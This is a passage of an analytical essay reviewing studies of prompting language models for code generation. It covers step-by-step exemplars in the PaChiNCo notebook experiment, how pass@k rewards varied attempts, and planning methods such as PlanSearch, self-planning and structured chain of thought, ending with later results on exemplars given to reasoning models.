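The 6-point gain comes from comparing step-by-step exemplars with no exemplars, so it does not isolate the effect of style. Yin and colleagues do not give the corresponding result for vanilla code exemplars, which might have produced much of the same gain.

### Explanations on Existing Tasks

On Existing Tasks, the differences between prompts were smaller, and explanations no longer came out on top:

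| Prompt | pass@30, Existing Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 78.3% |
| Baseline with more context | 79.9% |
| Vanilla exemplars | 80.5% |
| Step-by-step exemplars | 81.7% |
| With preamble | 81.3% |
| With preamble and explanations | 80.2% |

Exemplars with explanations scored 1.5 points below plain step-by-step exemplars and 0.3 points below vanilla ones. Yin and colleagues describe explanations in their appendix as less effective than both prompts without exemplars, but in their chart the exemplars with explanations score slightly higher than either prompt.

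Yin and colleagues offer two reasons for the reversal. One is that PaLM may have memorised solutions to the Existing Tasks. They had removed about 350,000 notebooks resembling those tasks from the data for the last stage of training, but PaLM could have seen similar code on the web earlier. If the model solves a problem by reproducing memorised code, a comment before every line would interrupt it, because the original code has no such comments. On this account, exemplars in an unfamiliar style should help less on Existing Tasks than on New Tasks, which the model can't have memorised.

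Their other reason is that many Existing Tasks are simple, while exemplars with explanations lead the model to write longer programs. On Existing Tasks, the average program grew from 1.8 lines and 4.1 pandas calls with vanilla exemplars to 3.4 lines and 5.4 calls with explanations. More operations bring more chances of an error, and an easy request doesn't need them. (Yin and colleagues write that over 70% of the Existing Tasks need fewer than four calls, but their breakdown puts only 178 of the 417 in that group, or 43%.)

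The breakdown by difficulty suggests that explanations lowered accuracy by adding unnecessary complexity rather than by disrupting memorised code. On the easiest New Tasks, exemplars with explanations also scored 2.6 points below plain step-by-step exemplars. Memorisation can't explain that loss, because the freelancers had only just written those problems. On the hardest Existing Tasks, where memorised code should be just as easy to disrupt, exemplars with explanations scored 0.6 points higher than plain step-by-step ones.

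The evidence for either account is thin. The easiest New Tasks number only 97. For the Existing Tasks as a whole, the standard error of a single score is about 2 points, so the loss of 1.5 points may be chance, as may the gain of 2.0 on New Tasks. The loss is about as credible as the gain, and if both are real, the best style of exemplar depends on the problems in the benchmark.

### Larger effects in the same experiment

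Other changes to the prompt mattered much more than style. When Yin and colleagues removed the description of the table from the baseline prompt, pass@30 on New Tasks fell from 47.7% to 36.1%. That 11.6-point loss is almost six times the gain from step-by-step code and would be statistically significant even if the two scores came from unrelated problems. The preprint shows nearly the same loss, from 48.6% to 37.2%. On Existing Tasks, the loss was only 3.3 points.

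Specifying the output format also raised accuracy. For 136 of the New Tasks, the freelancers had added details about the format to the request, such as which columns to show. Without these details, pass@30 on those tasks fell from 46.5% to 27.8%, which lowered the score for all New Tasks by 3.9 points.

Both changes remove facts the model needs. A program that refers to a column by the wrong name crashes, and references to columns or entries that don't exist were the main cause of crashes among PaChiNCo's programs. A model can sometimes guess a column name from the request or from earlier code, but not reliably. The prompts with and without the description therefore pose somewhat different tasks, much like the coursework problems with and without a test cell. The style of the exemplars adds no facts about the table, so even a small effect of style is more interesting for judging what the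 model can do.

The style comparison covers only PaChiNCo, because the few-shot prompts were too long for the public code models in the study. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 reached 54.7% on New Tasks without exemplars, 7.0 points above PaChiNCo's baseline but only 2.2 points above PaChiNCo with its best exemplars. A fair ranking would require testing both models with the same exemplars. Code-davinci-002 gained little from exemplars on ODEX, but those problems did not come from notebooks and nobody varied the style of the solutions.

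The pass@30 scores don't show whether step-by-step exemplars would help a user who asks for one program. With each few-shot style, about 15% of individual programs were correct, and Yin and colleagues attribute the higher pass@30 to more varied programs.

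## Why the step-by-step exemplars scored higher

The argument that variety explains the higher scores rests largely on the 15% of programs that were correct with each style of exemplar. Yin and colleagues mention this figure only in a side note in the published paper. They also pointed to variety in the preprint, but did not give the figure when discussing it.

The figure is hard to compare with Yin and colleagues' other results. It presumably comes from the 50 programs per problem that PaChiNCo generated at a temperature of 0.8. For pass@1, they used a temperature of 0.2, at which PaChiNCo solved 18.0% of New Tasks without exemplars. They don't report pass@1 at that temperature for any prompt with exemplars.

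### How pass@30 can rise while accuracy stays the same

Pass@k for a single problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is a concave function of p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. It rises steeply at first and then flattens out. Raising p from 0 to 1% adds 26 points to a problem's pass@30. Raising it from 10% to 11% adds 1.2 points, and raising it from 50% to 51% adds practically nothing, because thirty attempts with a 50% chance of success each almost never all fail. A prompt that lowers p on easy problems and raises it by the same amount on hard ones therefore leaves pass@1 unchanged but increases pass@30.

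Suppose that with prompt A, a model has p = 0.5 on 30% of the problems and no chance on the rest. With prompt B, it has p = 0.3 on 50% of the problems and no chance on the rest. Pass@1 is 15% in both cases, but the gap widens with k:

| k | Prompt A: p = 0.5 on 30% of problems | Prompt B: p = 0.3 on 50% of problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 29.1% | 41.6% |
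| 10 | 30.0% | 48.6% |
| 30 | 30.0% | 50.0% |

An average of 15% is therefore compatible with a wide range of pass@30 scores. If the model always solved the same 15% of the problems and never solved the others, pass@30 would also be 15%. If it had a 15% chance on every problem, pass@30 would be 99%. PaChiNCo's scores of about 50% lie between these extremes, and it would be enough for slightly more of the successes to fall on harder problems to add 2 points.

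The formula contains only p and k. If two sets of 50 programs contain the same number of correct ones, they have the same pass@30, even if the wrong programs are all identical in one set and all different in the other. Variety can raise pass@30 only by raising p, which happens when the model sometimes writes a correct program instead of repeating the same mistake.

A simple case is an ambiguous request, such as the one that didn't say whether to list a library branch with no late books. Suppose a benchmark has many such requests, and half of the reference answers list branches with a total of zero. A model that always leaves those branches out always solves half of the requests and never solves the rest. A model that picks an interpretation at random has p = 0.5 on every request. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the model that picks at random has a pass@30 of almost 100%, while the other stays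 at 50%. ARCADE contains many ambiguous requests, and earlier problems in the notebook resolved only a quarter of those in the sample that Yin and colleagues examined for the published version.

### What the 15% figure rules out

The equal shares of correct programs are good evidence against a general improvement. On hard problems, raising p by a quarter helps about as much as making a quarter more attempts. In the preprint, going from 20 to 30 attempts raised the baseline on New Tasks by 3.6 points, so a gain of 2.0 points matches what roughly a quarter more attempts would give. If step-by-step exemplars had raised p by a quarter on every problem, the share of correct programs would have risen from 15% to about 18%, and Yin and colleagues would probably have noticed.

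A small improvement on a few hard problems is much harder to rule out. Suppose step-by-step exemplars gave PaChiNCo a 3% chance on 22 of the 661 New Tasks that it previously couldn't solve at all, and changed nothing else. Pass@30 would rise by 2.0 points, the whole observed gain, but the share of correct programs would rise by only 0.1 points, too little to notice in a figure rounded to 15%. To tell this apart from a shift of successes between problems, we would need the success rate on each problem under each style, which Yin and colleagues don't report.

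### Two measures of variety

For each problem, Yin and colleagues measured variety by counting the different sequences of pandas calls among the 50 programs and the different outputs those programs produced. The chained and step-by-step versions of the library program make the same calls in the same order, so a change of layout alone doesn't count as variety.

Step-by-step exemplars increased both counts compared with the baselines, and explanations increased the number of call sequences further. Yin and colleagues plot these results as curves without giving averages, so it is hard to say how large the increases were.

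Both counts can also grow without any useful variety. Longer programs have more possible sequences of calls, and one unnecessary call, such as renumbering the rows of a table, creates a new sequence. According to a footnote in the preprint, two outputs count as the same only if they match exactly, so two tables that differ by an extra column count as different even though both might be scored as correct. About 85% of the programs were wrong, so a prompt that merely led to more kinds of mistakes would also produce more distinct outputs.

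Yin and colleagues also counted call sequences separately for the programs that ran without an error and for the correct programs, to check whether the variety came only from new mistakes. Step-by-step exemplars increased variety in both groups, and explanations increased it further. The added variety therefore included new ways to solve problems as well as new mistakes.

More variety did not always come with a higher pass@30, though. On Existing Tasks, exemplars with explanations again led to the most call sequences but a lower pass@30 than plain step-by-step exemplars. Variety helps only if the model doesn't lose too many correct programs on problems it can already solve, and on easy problems there is little to gain.

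### Choosing one program by vote

A user who gets 30 programs still has to find one that works. Yin and colleagues tried self-consistency, a method other researchers had introduced for chain-of-thought prompts. The software runs all the programs, groups them by output, and returns a program from the largest group. The idea is that correct programs produce the same output, while wrong ones can produce many different outputs.

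With step-by-step exemplars and explanations, the one program chosen in this way, without knowing the answer, was correct slightly more often on New Tasks than the baseline's pass@5 of 30.5%, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts is correct. In the preprint, Yin and colleagues described the two results as on par. This method requires the model to write up to 50 programs and the software to run them.

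Voting benefits from variety in a way that pass@30 does not, because its result also depends on how the wrong programs are distributed. Suppose 10 of 50 programs are correct. If 15 of the wrong programs produce the same output, the vote returns a wrong program. If the 40 wrong programs are split evenly among 20 different outputs, the 10 correct ones form the largest group and the vote returns a correct program. A prompt that makes the mistakes more varied can therefore improve the single answer a user receives, even if it doesn't change p on any problem.

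The comparison with pass@5 doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the baseline had no exemplars and no vote. Yin and colleagues also applied the vote to every prompt and report that the step-by-step prompts did much better than the baselines, but they show this only in a chart. On Existing Tasks, plain step-by-step exemplars still improved voting accuracy, while explanations lowered it.

### Other possible explanations

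**Longer programs.** Programs averaged about 50 tokens after vanilla exemplars, 57 after step-by-step exemplars, and 63 plus comments after exemplars with explanations (average lines of code multiplied by average tokens per line). The model may have benefited from the additional computation. Wei and colleagues tested this idea for maths by having the model write dots, but the notebook experiment had no such control. Length alone is a poor explanation of the results, since explanations added more than three lines of comments to the average program but only 0.6 points to pass@30.

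Length and variety could still be parts of the same explanation. Each additional token is another point at which two attempts can diverge, and an early comment or variable name influences the code that follows. Raising the temperature for the vanilla prompt would test the effect of variety without changing the style. If vanilla exemplars at a higher temperature reached the same pass@30 as step-by-step exemplars, the higher score would not depend on the step-by-step style.

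A clearer task format probably doesn't explain why step-by-step exemplars scored higher than vanilla ones. All the exemplar styles show the model equally well that a request comes first and a short solution follows, though this could explain why vanilla exemplars beat the baseline. Many step-by-step solutions store the answer under the name `result`, whereas vanilla solutions tend to end with a bare expression. If this difference made it easier for the scoring script to find the answer, it would help on easy problems too, and the share of correct programs should have risen.

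**More complete programs.** On New Tasks, PaChiNCo used fewer pandas calls than the reference solutions after vanilla exemplars, and step-by-step exemplars narrowed the gap. Its vanilla programs may therefore have left out necessary operations. The numbers for Existing Tasks fit this surprisingly well. The reference solutions average 4.3 calls, and so did the programs written after step-by-step exemplars, which had the highest pass@30. Vanilla exemplars led to 4.1 calls and explanations to 5.4, and both did worse. (The two kinds of average may not be fully comparable, since the one for reference solutions covers only solutions that use pandas.)

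But if missing operations were the main problem, step-by-step exemplars should have had their largest gains over vanilla ones on problems with long solutions, and they didn't. This explanation is still plausible for a small number of problems, like the 22 in the example above.

**Less recall of memorised code.** Chained one-line code resembles much of PaChiNCo's training data. Exemplars in a less common style might stop the model from reproducing a familiar line that doesn't fit the request. Yin and colleagues raise the opposite concern about Existing Tasks, where the familiar line may well be the right answer. If both ideas are correct, step-by-step exemplars should help more on New Tasks. They raised scores by 2.0 points on New Tasks and 1.2 on Existing Tasks, but this 0.8-point difference is well within the noise, and New Tasks are also harder.

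The experiment distinguishes the effect of style from the effect of having exemplars at all, and the 15% figure is evidence against explanations that predict generally better programs. Variety, length and the number of library calls increased together from one style to the next, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Results at several values of k would have helped distinguish an effect of variety from a general improvement. If variety is the cause, two prompts should score about the same at k = 1 and differ more as k grows, as in the table above. A general improvement would already be visible at k = 1. Yin and colleagues report results for the exemplar prompts only at k = 30, but two later studies of other prompting methods cover a range of k.

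### Searching over plans

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) introduces PlanSearch, a method designed to increase variety directly. PlanSearch first prompts a model for observations about a problem, usually three to six. It then prompts the model to derive further observations from every combination of up to two of these. For each resulting combination, the model writes a solution in words, then another on the assumption that the first is wrong. Finally, the model turns each solution into pseudocode and the pseudocode into Python. This usually yields 300 to 400 programs per problem.

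Wang and colleagues compared PlanSearch with repeated sampling from an ordinary few-shot prompt. One of their benchmarks was LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, from which they took problems dated May to September 2024:

| Model | Repeated sampling, pass@1 | Repeated sampling, pass@200 | PlanSearch, pass@200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 64.9% |
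| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.3% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the most from PlanSearch at k = 200, but PlanSearch lowered its pass@1, as it did for several other models. In one comparison, PlanSearch had no clear advantage until k reached 4. Wang and colleagues give much the same explanation for this as Yin and colleagues give for their result. Spreading attempts over more ideas makes each idea, including the correct one, less likely in a given attempt, but makes it more likely that at least one attempt uses a correct idea.

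Another experiment tested whether the idea behind a program determines its success. GPT-4o-mini wrote five plans for each of 75 problems that it had solved on some attempts but not on others, then wrote 25 programs from each plan. The success rate for a given plan tended to be close to either 0% or 100%. In a separate test, a 10-token hint about a correct solution raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy considerably, so the model could often write the program once it had the right idea.

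This supplies a mechanism that was missing from the concavity argument. When a model keeps returning to one plan, p is near 0 or 1 on each problem, so more attempts add little to pass@k. Switching between plans gives intermediate values of p, and pass@k keeps rising with more attempts.

Wang and colleagues' measure of variety is also less sensitive to superficial differences than a count of call sequences. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether pairs of programs for the same problem used similar ideas, and defined the diversity score as the share of pairs it classified as different. If 40 programs divide evenly between two ideas, the score is about 51%, however much the code varies within each half. Across models and prompting methods, higher scores were associated with larger relative gains between one attempt and 200. This is only a correlation, and it depends on a small model to classify ideas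 as similar.

As with self-consistency, selecting among varied samples can reduce the number of attempts needed. The benchmark problems come with a few public tests, and Wang and colleagues discarded programs that failed them. With this filter, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with PlanSearch solved 77.1% of the problems in 20 attempts, as many as it had solved in 200 without the filter. The filter also raised PlanSearch's pass@1 well above that of repeated sampling.

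PlanSearch needs more computation for each program, though Wang and colleagues report that it also scores higher at equal computation if the budget is large enough. Its programs may not be independent, because many of them share observations, so the usual pass@k formula is only approximate. More importantly, PlanSearch forces the model to consider different ideas, whereas the step-by-step exemplars in the notebook experiment only show a different way of laying out code. The PlanSearch results make the variety explanation more credible, but they can't show that exemplar style has the same effect.

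### Rewriting problems as stories

StoryCoder (2026), which tested models on programming problems rewritten as short narratives, found a similar dependence on k. For each problem, Jang and colleagues compared ten attempts at the original wording with ten attempts using five narratives, each given once alone and once with the original wording. The narratives had no consistent advantage up to about four attempts. With more attempts they scored higher, and the gap kept growing on LiveCodeBench and on contest problems from Codeforces. On HumanEval the gap shrank as k increased, presumably because the models could solve most of these easier problems in a few attempts with either prompt.

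Jang and colleagues also tried plain paraphrases, which vary the wording but not the structure of the problem. The average pass@10 of eight open models was:

| Benchmark | Original wording | Paraphrases | Narratives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 81.3% | 83.8% | 89.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.4% | 27.2% | 32.2% |
| Codeforces | 18.0% | 19.3% | 27.4% |

Paraphrases brought only a small part of the gain, so varying the wording of the prompt seems to matter much less than varying the approach to the problem. This agrees with the PlanSearch results. The model that wrote the narratives may also have done some of the problem-solving, so they didn't test the effect of variety alone.

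The low sampling temperature of 0.2 probably exaggerated the advantage of the narratives. With the original wording, five of the eight open models had the same pass@10 as pass@5 on HumanEval. Since five more attempts solved no more problems, almost any source of variety would have looked good in comparison. The PlanSearch baseline is more convincing in this respect, because Wang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1.2 before choosing 0.9.

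The narratives may also have improved some individual programs. When Gemini 2.5 Flash solved problems from its own narratives, Jang and colleagues found that it chose the wrong algorithm less often and made fewer coding errors on problems where the results had been mixed. In one set of tests with this model, narratives scored higher at every k.

With newer models, the gains at k = 5 were small. On the 175 LiveCodeBench problems, adding a narrative to the original wording raised pass@5 from 61.1% to 61.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, from 51.4% to 53.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, and from 65.1% to 66.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models solved one, four and three more problems respectively, which could easily be chance.

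## 2023 to 2026: from plans requested in the prompt to models trained to reason

PlanSearch used plans to vary a model's attempts. The first planning prompts for code, from 2023, more simply had the model write one plan before coding so that its program would be more likely to work. These prompts raised pass@1, whereas step-by-step exemplars had apparently not raised it for PaChiNCo. By 2025, though, developers were training models to reason without being asked, and some of those models did worse when the prompt showed them how to reason.

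### Self-planning

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models*, divided the work into two calls to the same model:

1. The first prompt contains eight exemplars, each with a problem and a numbered plan but no code. The new problem comes last, and the model writes a plan for it.
2. The second prompt contains the new problem and its plan, without the exemplars. The model then writes the program.

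Each step of a plan is a short command that covers one easy subtask, and steps can include conditions and loops. "Check if a number is prime" is a suitable step, but an explanation of which divisors to try is too detailed. For the library request, a plan might read:

1. Keep the loans that are more than 14 days late.
2. Add up the fines for each branch.
3. Sort the totals from largest to smallest.

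In one HumanEval problem, the program must return the n-th number that is both a Fibonacci number and a prime. Without a plan, code-davinci-002 copied the five sample results from the prompt into its program and then calculated Fibonacci numbers without checking whether they were prime. With self-planning, it wrote a four-step plan and then put the prime check in a separate function.

Jiang and colleagues report gains of up to 25.4% over a prompt without exemplars and up to 11.9% over chain of thought. These are relative changes on HumanEval, equal to 12.2 and 6.4 percentage points. The table gives pass@1 for code-davinci-002:

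| Prompt | HumanEval | HumanEval with extra tests | MBPP (checked subset) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No exemplars | 48.1% | 37.2% | 49.8% |
| Exemplars with code only | 52.6% | 44.2% | 53.5% |
| Chain of thought | 53.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Self-planning | 60.3% | 46.2% | 55.7% |
| Plan derived from the reference solution | 74.4% | 57.7% | 65.1% |

The exemplars came from HumanEval itself, which left 156 problems for the test. Self-planning solved 94 of them (60%), chain of thought 84 (54%), ordinary exemplars 82 (53%), and the prompt without exemplars 75 (48%). Self-planning's gain over the prompt without exemplars is the only one clearly larger than the roughly 8 points that Wang considers detectable in such a comparison.

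With more than 100 additional tests per problem, self-planning solved 72 problems and chain of thought 71, so almost all of self-planning's lead had come from programs that passed the original tests but failed stricter ones. On MBPP, self-planning was only 1.2 points ahead of chain of thought.

Jiang and colleagues also divided HumanEval by difficulty, using GPT-4 ratings that they reviewed. Self-planning beat the prompt without exemplars by 6 points on the easiest problems and by 19 points on each of the two harder groups. This supports the idea that planning matters most when a problem has several parts. Self-planning's lead over chain of thought also grew with difficulty, from 3 to 13 points, but the hardest group has only 43 problems, so 13 points is a difference of five or six problems.

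To benefit from its own plans, a model has to be able to write good ones. With four exemplars, the smaller code-cushman-001 scored 34.0% without a plan and 30.1% with its own plans. When Jiang and colleagues gave it plans written by code-davinci-002, it scored 44.9%, so it could evidently use plans that it couldn't write. That score partly reflects the larger model's ability, much as some of StoryCoder's gains may reflect the ability of the model that wrote the stories.

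At higher k, self-planning's advantage over prompting without exemplars nearly disappeared, the reverse of the pattern in the notebook experiment. Its pass@10 on HumanEval was 76.3%, compared with 75.0% without exemplars and 68.6% for chain of thought. A likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues generated one plan per problem and used it for all ten programs, so when the plan was wrong, the extra attempts helped little.

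### Structured chain of thought

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*, argued that plain prose is too ambiguous for planning a program. A step such as "iterate through the list" doesn't show which of the later steps belong inside the loop. They therefore asked the model to build its plan from sequences, branches and loops, which together can express any program. The plan also begins with the program's input and output. For the library request, it could look like this:

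```text
Input: loans: a table with branch, days_late and fine
Output: totals: the fines per branch, largest first
1: for each loan in loans do
2:     if the loan is more than 14 days late then
3:         add its fine to the total for its branch
4: sort the totals from largest to smallest
5: return the totals
```

This method also uses two calls. The prompt for the first contains three exemplars with plans. The prompt for the second contains plans together with code, a warning that the plan for the new problem may contain errors, and an instruction to check that plan before writing the program.

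Li and colleagues tested the method on an early version of ChatGPT and on Codex, by which they mean code-davinci-002. They sampled 20 programs per problem, with these pass@1 scores:

| Prompt | ChatGPT, HumanEval | ChatGPT, MBPP | Codex, HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 49.7% | 37.1% | 40.2% |
| Few-shot, code only | 52.5% | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| Chain of thought | 53.3% | 41.8% | 43.8% |
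| Structured chain of thought | 60.6% | 47.0% | 49.8% |

Ordinary chain of thought added less than 1 point to few-shot prompting on HumanEval. The structured version added 7 more points for ChatGPT and 6 for Codex. The result didn't depend much on who wrote the example plans. ChatGPT scored between 59.5% and 60.6% whether a doctoral student, a product manager or a developer wrote them.

As with self-planning, the advantage of structured plans shrank with more attempts. With ChatGPT on HumanEval, they led ordinary chain of thought by less than 2 points at k = 5, even though each program had its own plan. Structured plans seem mainly to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time.

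### What the comparisons held fixed

Li and colleagues used the same models, exemplar problems and total length limit for both kinds of chain of thought, but different temperatures. They sampled all baseline output at 0.8, while for the structured method they sampled plans at 0.8 and code at 0. A low temperature tends to favour pass@1, so some of the structured method's 7-point lead could come from the sampling. The structured method also used two calls and an instruction to look for errors.

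Two variants help separate these effects. When Li and colleagues replaced the branches and loops with prose steps but kept the input and output lines, ChatGPT scored 55.7% on HumanEval. With pseudocode, a more detailed plan that reads almost like a program, it scored 55.2%. If both variants used the same calls and temperatures as the full method, the branches and loops account for about 5 of the 7 points.

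Jiang and colleagues' main comparison changes several things at once. Self-planning used 1,885 input tokens on average, compared with 131 for the prompt without exemplars, and needed an extra call. One of their variants avoids most of these differences by showing the problem, plan and code together in each exemplar and having the model write its plan and program in a single response. This variant scored 62.8%, 10.2 points higher than a prompt whose exemplars contained only code. The two prompts used the same exemplar problems, model and number of calls, so this is the best evidence in the study that the plans themselves helped.

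The output still became longer, but length doesn't predict the scores well:

| Prompt (code-davinci-002, HumanEval) | Output tokens | pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No exemplars | 42 | 48.1% |
| Plan reduced to keywords | 85 | 61.5% |
| Self-planning | 111 | 60.3% |
| Chain of thought | 124 | 53.9% |
| "Let's think step by step", two calls | 382 | 50.6% |

The keyword plans did at least as well as full sentences, and the longest outputs barely beat having no plan. "Let's think step by step" scored 18.0% with one call and 50.6% with two, so much of the loss in accuracy with one call probably came from the form of the response rather than from bad reasoning.

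Both groups tested code-davinci-002 on HumanEval. Without exemplars, its pass@1 was 48.1% in Jiang and colleagues' study and 40.2% in Li and colleagues' study. With ordinary exemplars, it was 52.6% and 42.9%. Jiang and colleagues used greedy decoding, eight exemplars and slightly fewer problems, while Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 and three exemplars from MBPP. These differences moved the few-shot score by almost 10 points, more than either planning method in its standard form gained over ordinary exemplars.

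### A plan in words or steps in the code

In their survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*, Pujar, Ceka and colleagues (2025) distinguish plans in natural language from reasoning that uses the structure of code. They put self-planning and PlanSearch in the first group and structured chain of thought in the second. The step-by-step exemplars in the notebook experiment fit neither group well, because their steps are part of the program.

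A model that writes a plan first has to choose its whole approach before writing any code. Python never runs the plan, and the program can depart from it. In step-by-step code, each step runs as part of the program, and the model can choose later steps after seeing the code for earlier ones. The explained exemplars in the notebook experiment fall between the two, because their comments could serve as a plan but each one appears just before the line it describes.

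Jiang and colleagues' chain-of-thought baseline resembles those explained exemplars. They had a model write detailed comments for the reference solutions, then turned the comments into numbered lists placed before the code. On HumanEval, this scored 1.3 points higher than exemplars with code alone, a difference of two problems. Explanations had added similarly little to PaChiNCo's pass@30 on New Tasks. Jiang and colleagues argue that describing a solution in such detail is about as hard as writing the code. Li and colleagues' result for pseudocode also suggests that a useful plan leaves out most of the detail.

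None of these studies compares the two kinds of decomposition fairly. A fair comparison would need to use the same model and exemplar problems, put the steps either in a plan before chained code or in the code itself, and report scores at several values of k.

### Plans for newer models

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, repeated both planning methods with models up to GPT-5. They had GPT-5-mini write the plans and gave these to every model. In another condition, they supplied reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The average pass@1 on six Python benchmarks and on problems in 12 programming languages was:

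| Added to the problem | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Python | GPT-5, Python | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12 languages | GPT-5, 12 languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 46.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 85.5% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 45.7% | 59.1% | 56.5% | 86.2% |
| Plan | 55.2% | 61.1% | 71.2% | 83.5% |
| Structured plan | 55.1% | 60.1% | 70.6% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | 58.4% | 61.3% | 76.6% | 83.3% |

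A plan raised GPT-3.5's score by 9 points on the Python benchmarks and by 16 across the 12 languages. It raised GPT-5's score by 1 point on the Python benchmarks and lowered it by 2 across the 12 languages. Jin and colleagues conclude that large models have mostly internalised the reasoning that smaller models need from outside.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the older model had help from much stronger ones. With reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 in its prompt, GPT-3.5 came within 1.5 points of unaided GPT-5 on the Python benchmarks. This doesn't show that GPT-3.5 could have reasoned that well with a better prompt. GPT-5 was given plans from a smaller model in its own family, and those plans may have added little.

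With a plan, GPT-5's score on MHPP, a set of 210 harder problems, rose from 57.1% to 68.1%, while its average on the other five benchmarks fell by 0.7 points. Even a strong model can apparently benefit from a plan on some kinds of problem, and an average over easy and hard benchmarks can hide this, as GPT-5's does.

*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer instruction-tuned models on 218 Python functions from real projects. One prompt asked the model to express all its reasoning steps in code, which is close to asking for step-by-step code. Others included ordinary examples, or examples with both correct and deliberately scrambled explanations. The gains from such prompts shrank or became losses between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but examples still helped Qwen2.5 7B substantially, as they had helped Qwen2 7B.

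None of these six models is a reasoning model, so training for long reasoning can't be the only cause of the decline. A newer release date alone doesn't seem to be enough either, since the gains persisted across the two Qwen models, which are the same size. In the Mistral pair, where the results were mixed, the newer model has 123 billion parameters and the older one has 7 billion. A model's general strength may matter more than its generation.

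### How a model learns to reason without exemplars

Planning prompts include examples that show a model what its reasoning should look like. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model to reason instead. For an early version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek started with a base model and applied reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. DeepSeek did not use human-written solutions as examples at this stage.

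For each training problem, the model writes a group of answers. Fixed rules then assign each answer a reward r, and the algorithm compares this with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for the correct answer and −0.6 for each of the others. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

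*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a later analysis of R1-Zero, reports that the model's rewards depended on the accuracy and format of its answers. The reward rules did not prescribe a plan or particular reasoning steps. As training went on, the responses became longer and more accurate, and the model began to reconsider its earlier work, often after words such as "wait" or "alternatively".

The DeepSeek report says that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the performance of the finished model, R1, and recommends that users describe the problem and specify the output format without giving examples. It presents this as an observation from DeepSeek's own evaluations and gives no scores with it. The advice applies to one model from early 2025, but it reverses the usual advice for the code models of 2021 and 2022.

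### Exemplars given to reasoning models

The largest loss on a coding task comes from *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026). It tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, with greedy decoding. Without exemplars, the model solved around 40% of the Java problems. With a minimal system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) and the same three exemplars before every problem, it solved 14.35%. More detailed system prompts reduced the loss but didn't remove it.

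A drop of about 25 points seems too large to come from slightly worse reasoning. The exemplars may have misled the model about the form of the answer. The model did better when the software retrieved exemplars for each problem instead of using a fixed set, so badly matched exemplars account for part of the drop.

Well-matched exemplars can also lower accuracy, at least outside programming. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave several reasoning models worked solutions chosen for their relevance to each question. Accuracy fell for every model on both AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On AIME, one worked solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The worked solutions contained long reasoning, so these results may not apply to short code exemplars.

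Other results favour exemplars for some tasks. *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?* (Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 prompting techniques on ten software tasks. With OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, retrieved exemplars were the best technique for translating code between languages and for writing assertions (the lines of a test that check a result), but the worst for writing code from a description.

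Santana Junior and colleagues scored these three tasks by the similarity of the output to a reference text, not by running the code. Similar exemplars can show the expected names and wording, which raises the score even if the program is no more correct. On assertions, the study's four models averaged 65 with retrieved exemplars and 25 with a simple instruction. This shows that exemplars can usefully convey a project's conventions to a model, but it doesn't show better reasoning.

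In *Qiskit QuantumKatas*, Cruz-Benito and Faro (2026) did run the code, testing 16 models with seven kinds of prompt on 350 tasks for Qiskit, a Python library for quantum computing. The average pass rate was 57.8% with five examples in the prompt and 56.3% with a chain-of-thought prompt. But chain of thought was the best prompt for three models, including the reasoning models GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cruz-Benito and Faro take this as evidence that chain-of-thought prompts help reasoning models and hurt others.

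Chance could explain much of that pattern. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt. If all seven prompts were equally good, any one of them would still come first for two or three of the 16 models. The study's standard system prompt also instructs models to return only code. If it stayed in place for the chain-of-thought prompt, ordinary models received contradictory instructions, while reasoning models could still reason before answering. The results are still a reason to doubt a general rule that reasoning models should never receive step-by-step instructions.

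*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) makes the strongest claim in favour of prompting. It found that chain-of-thought prompts improved the performance of reasoning models in most cases, and that prompts with one example worked best. The study attributes part of the improvement to less overthinking. On complex datasets, a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters had reconsidered its work more than 800 times per question on average.

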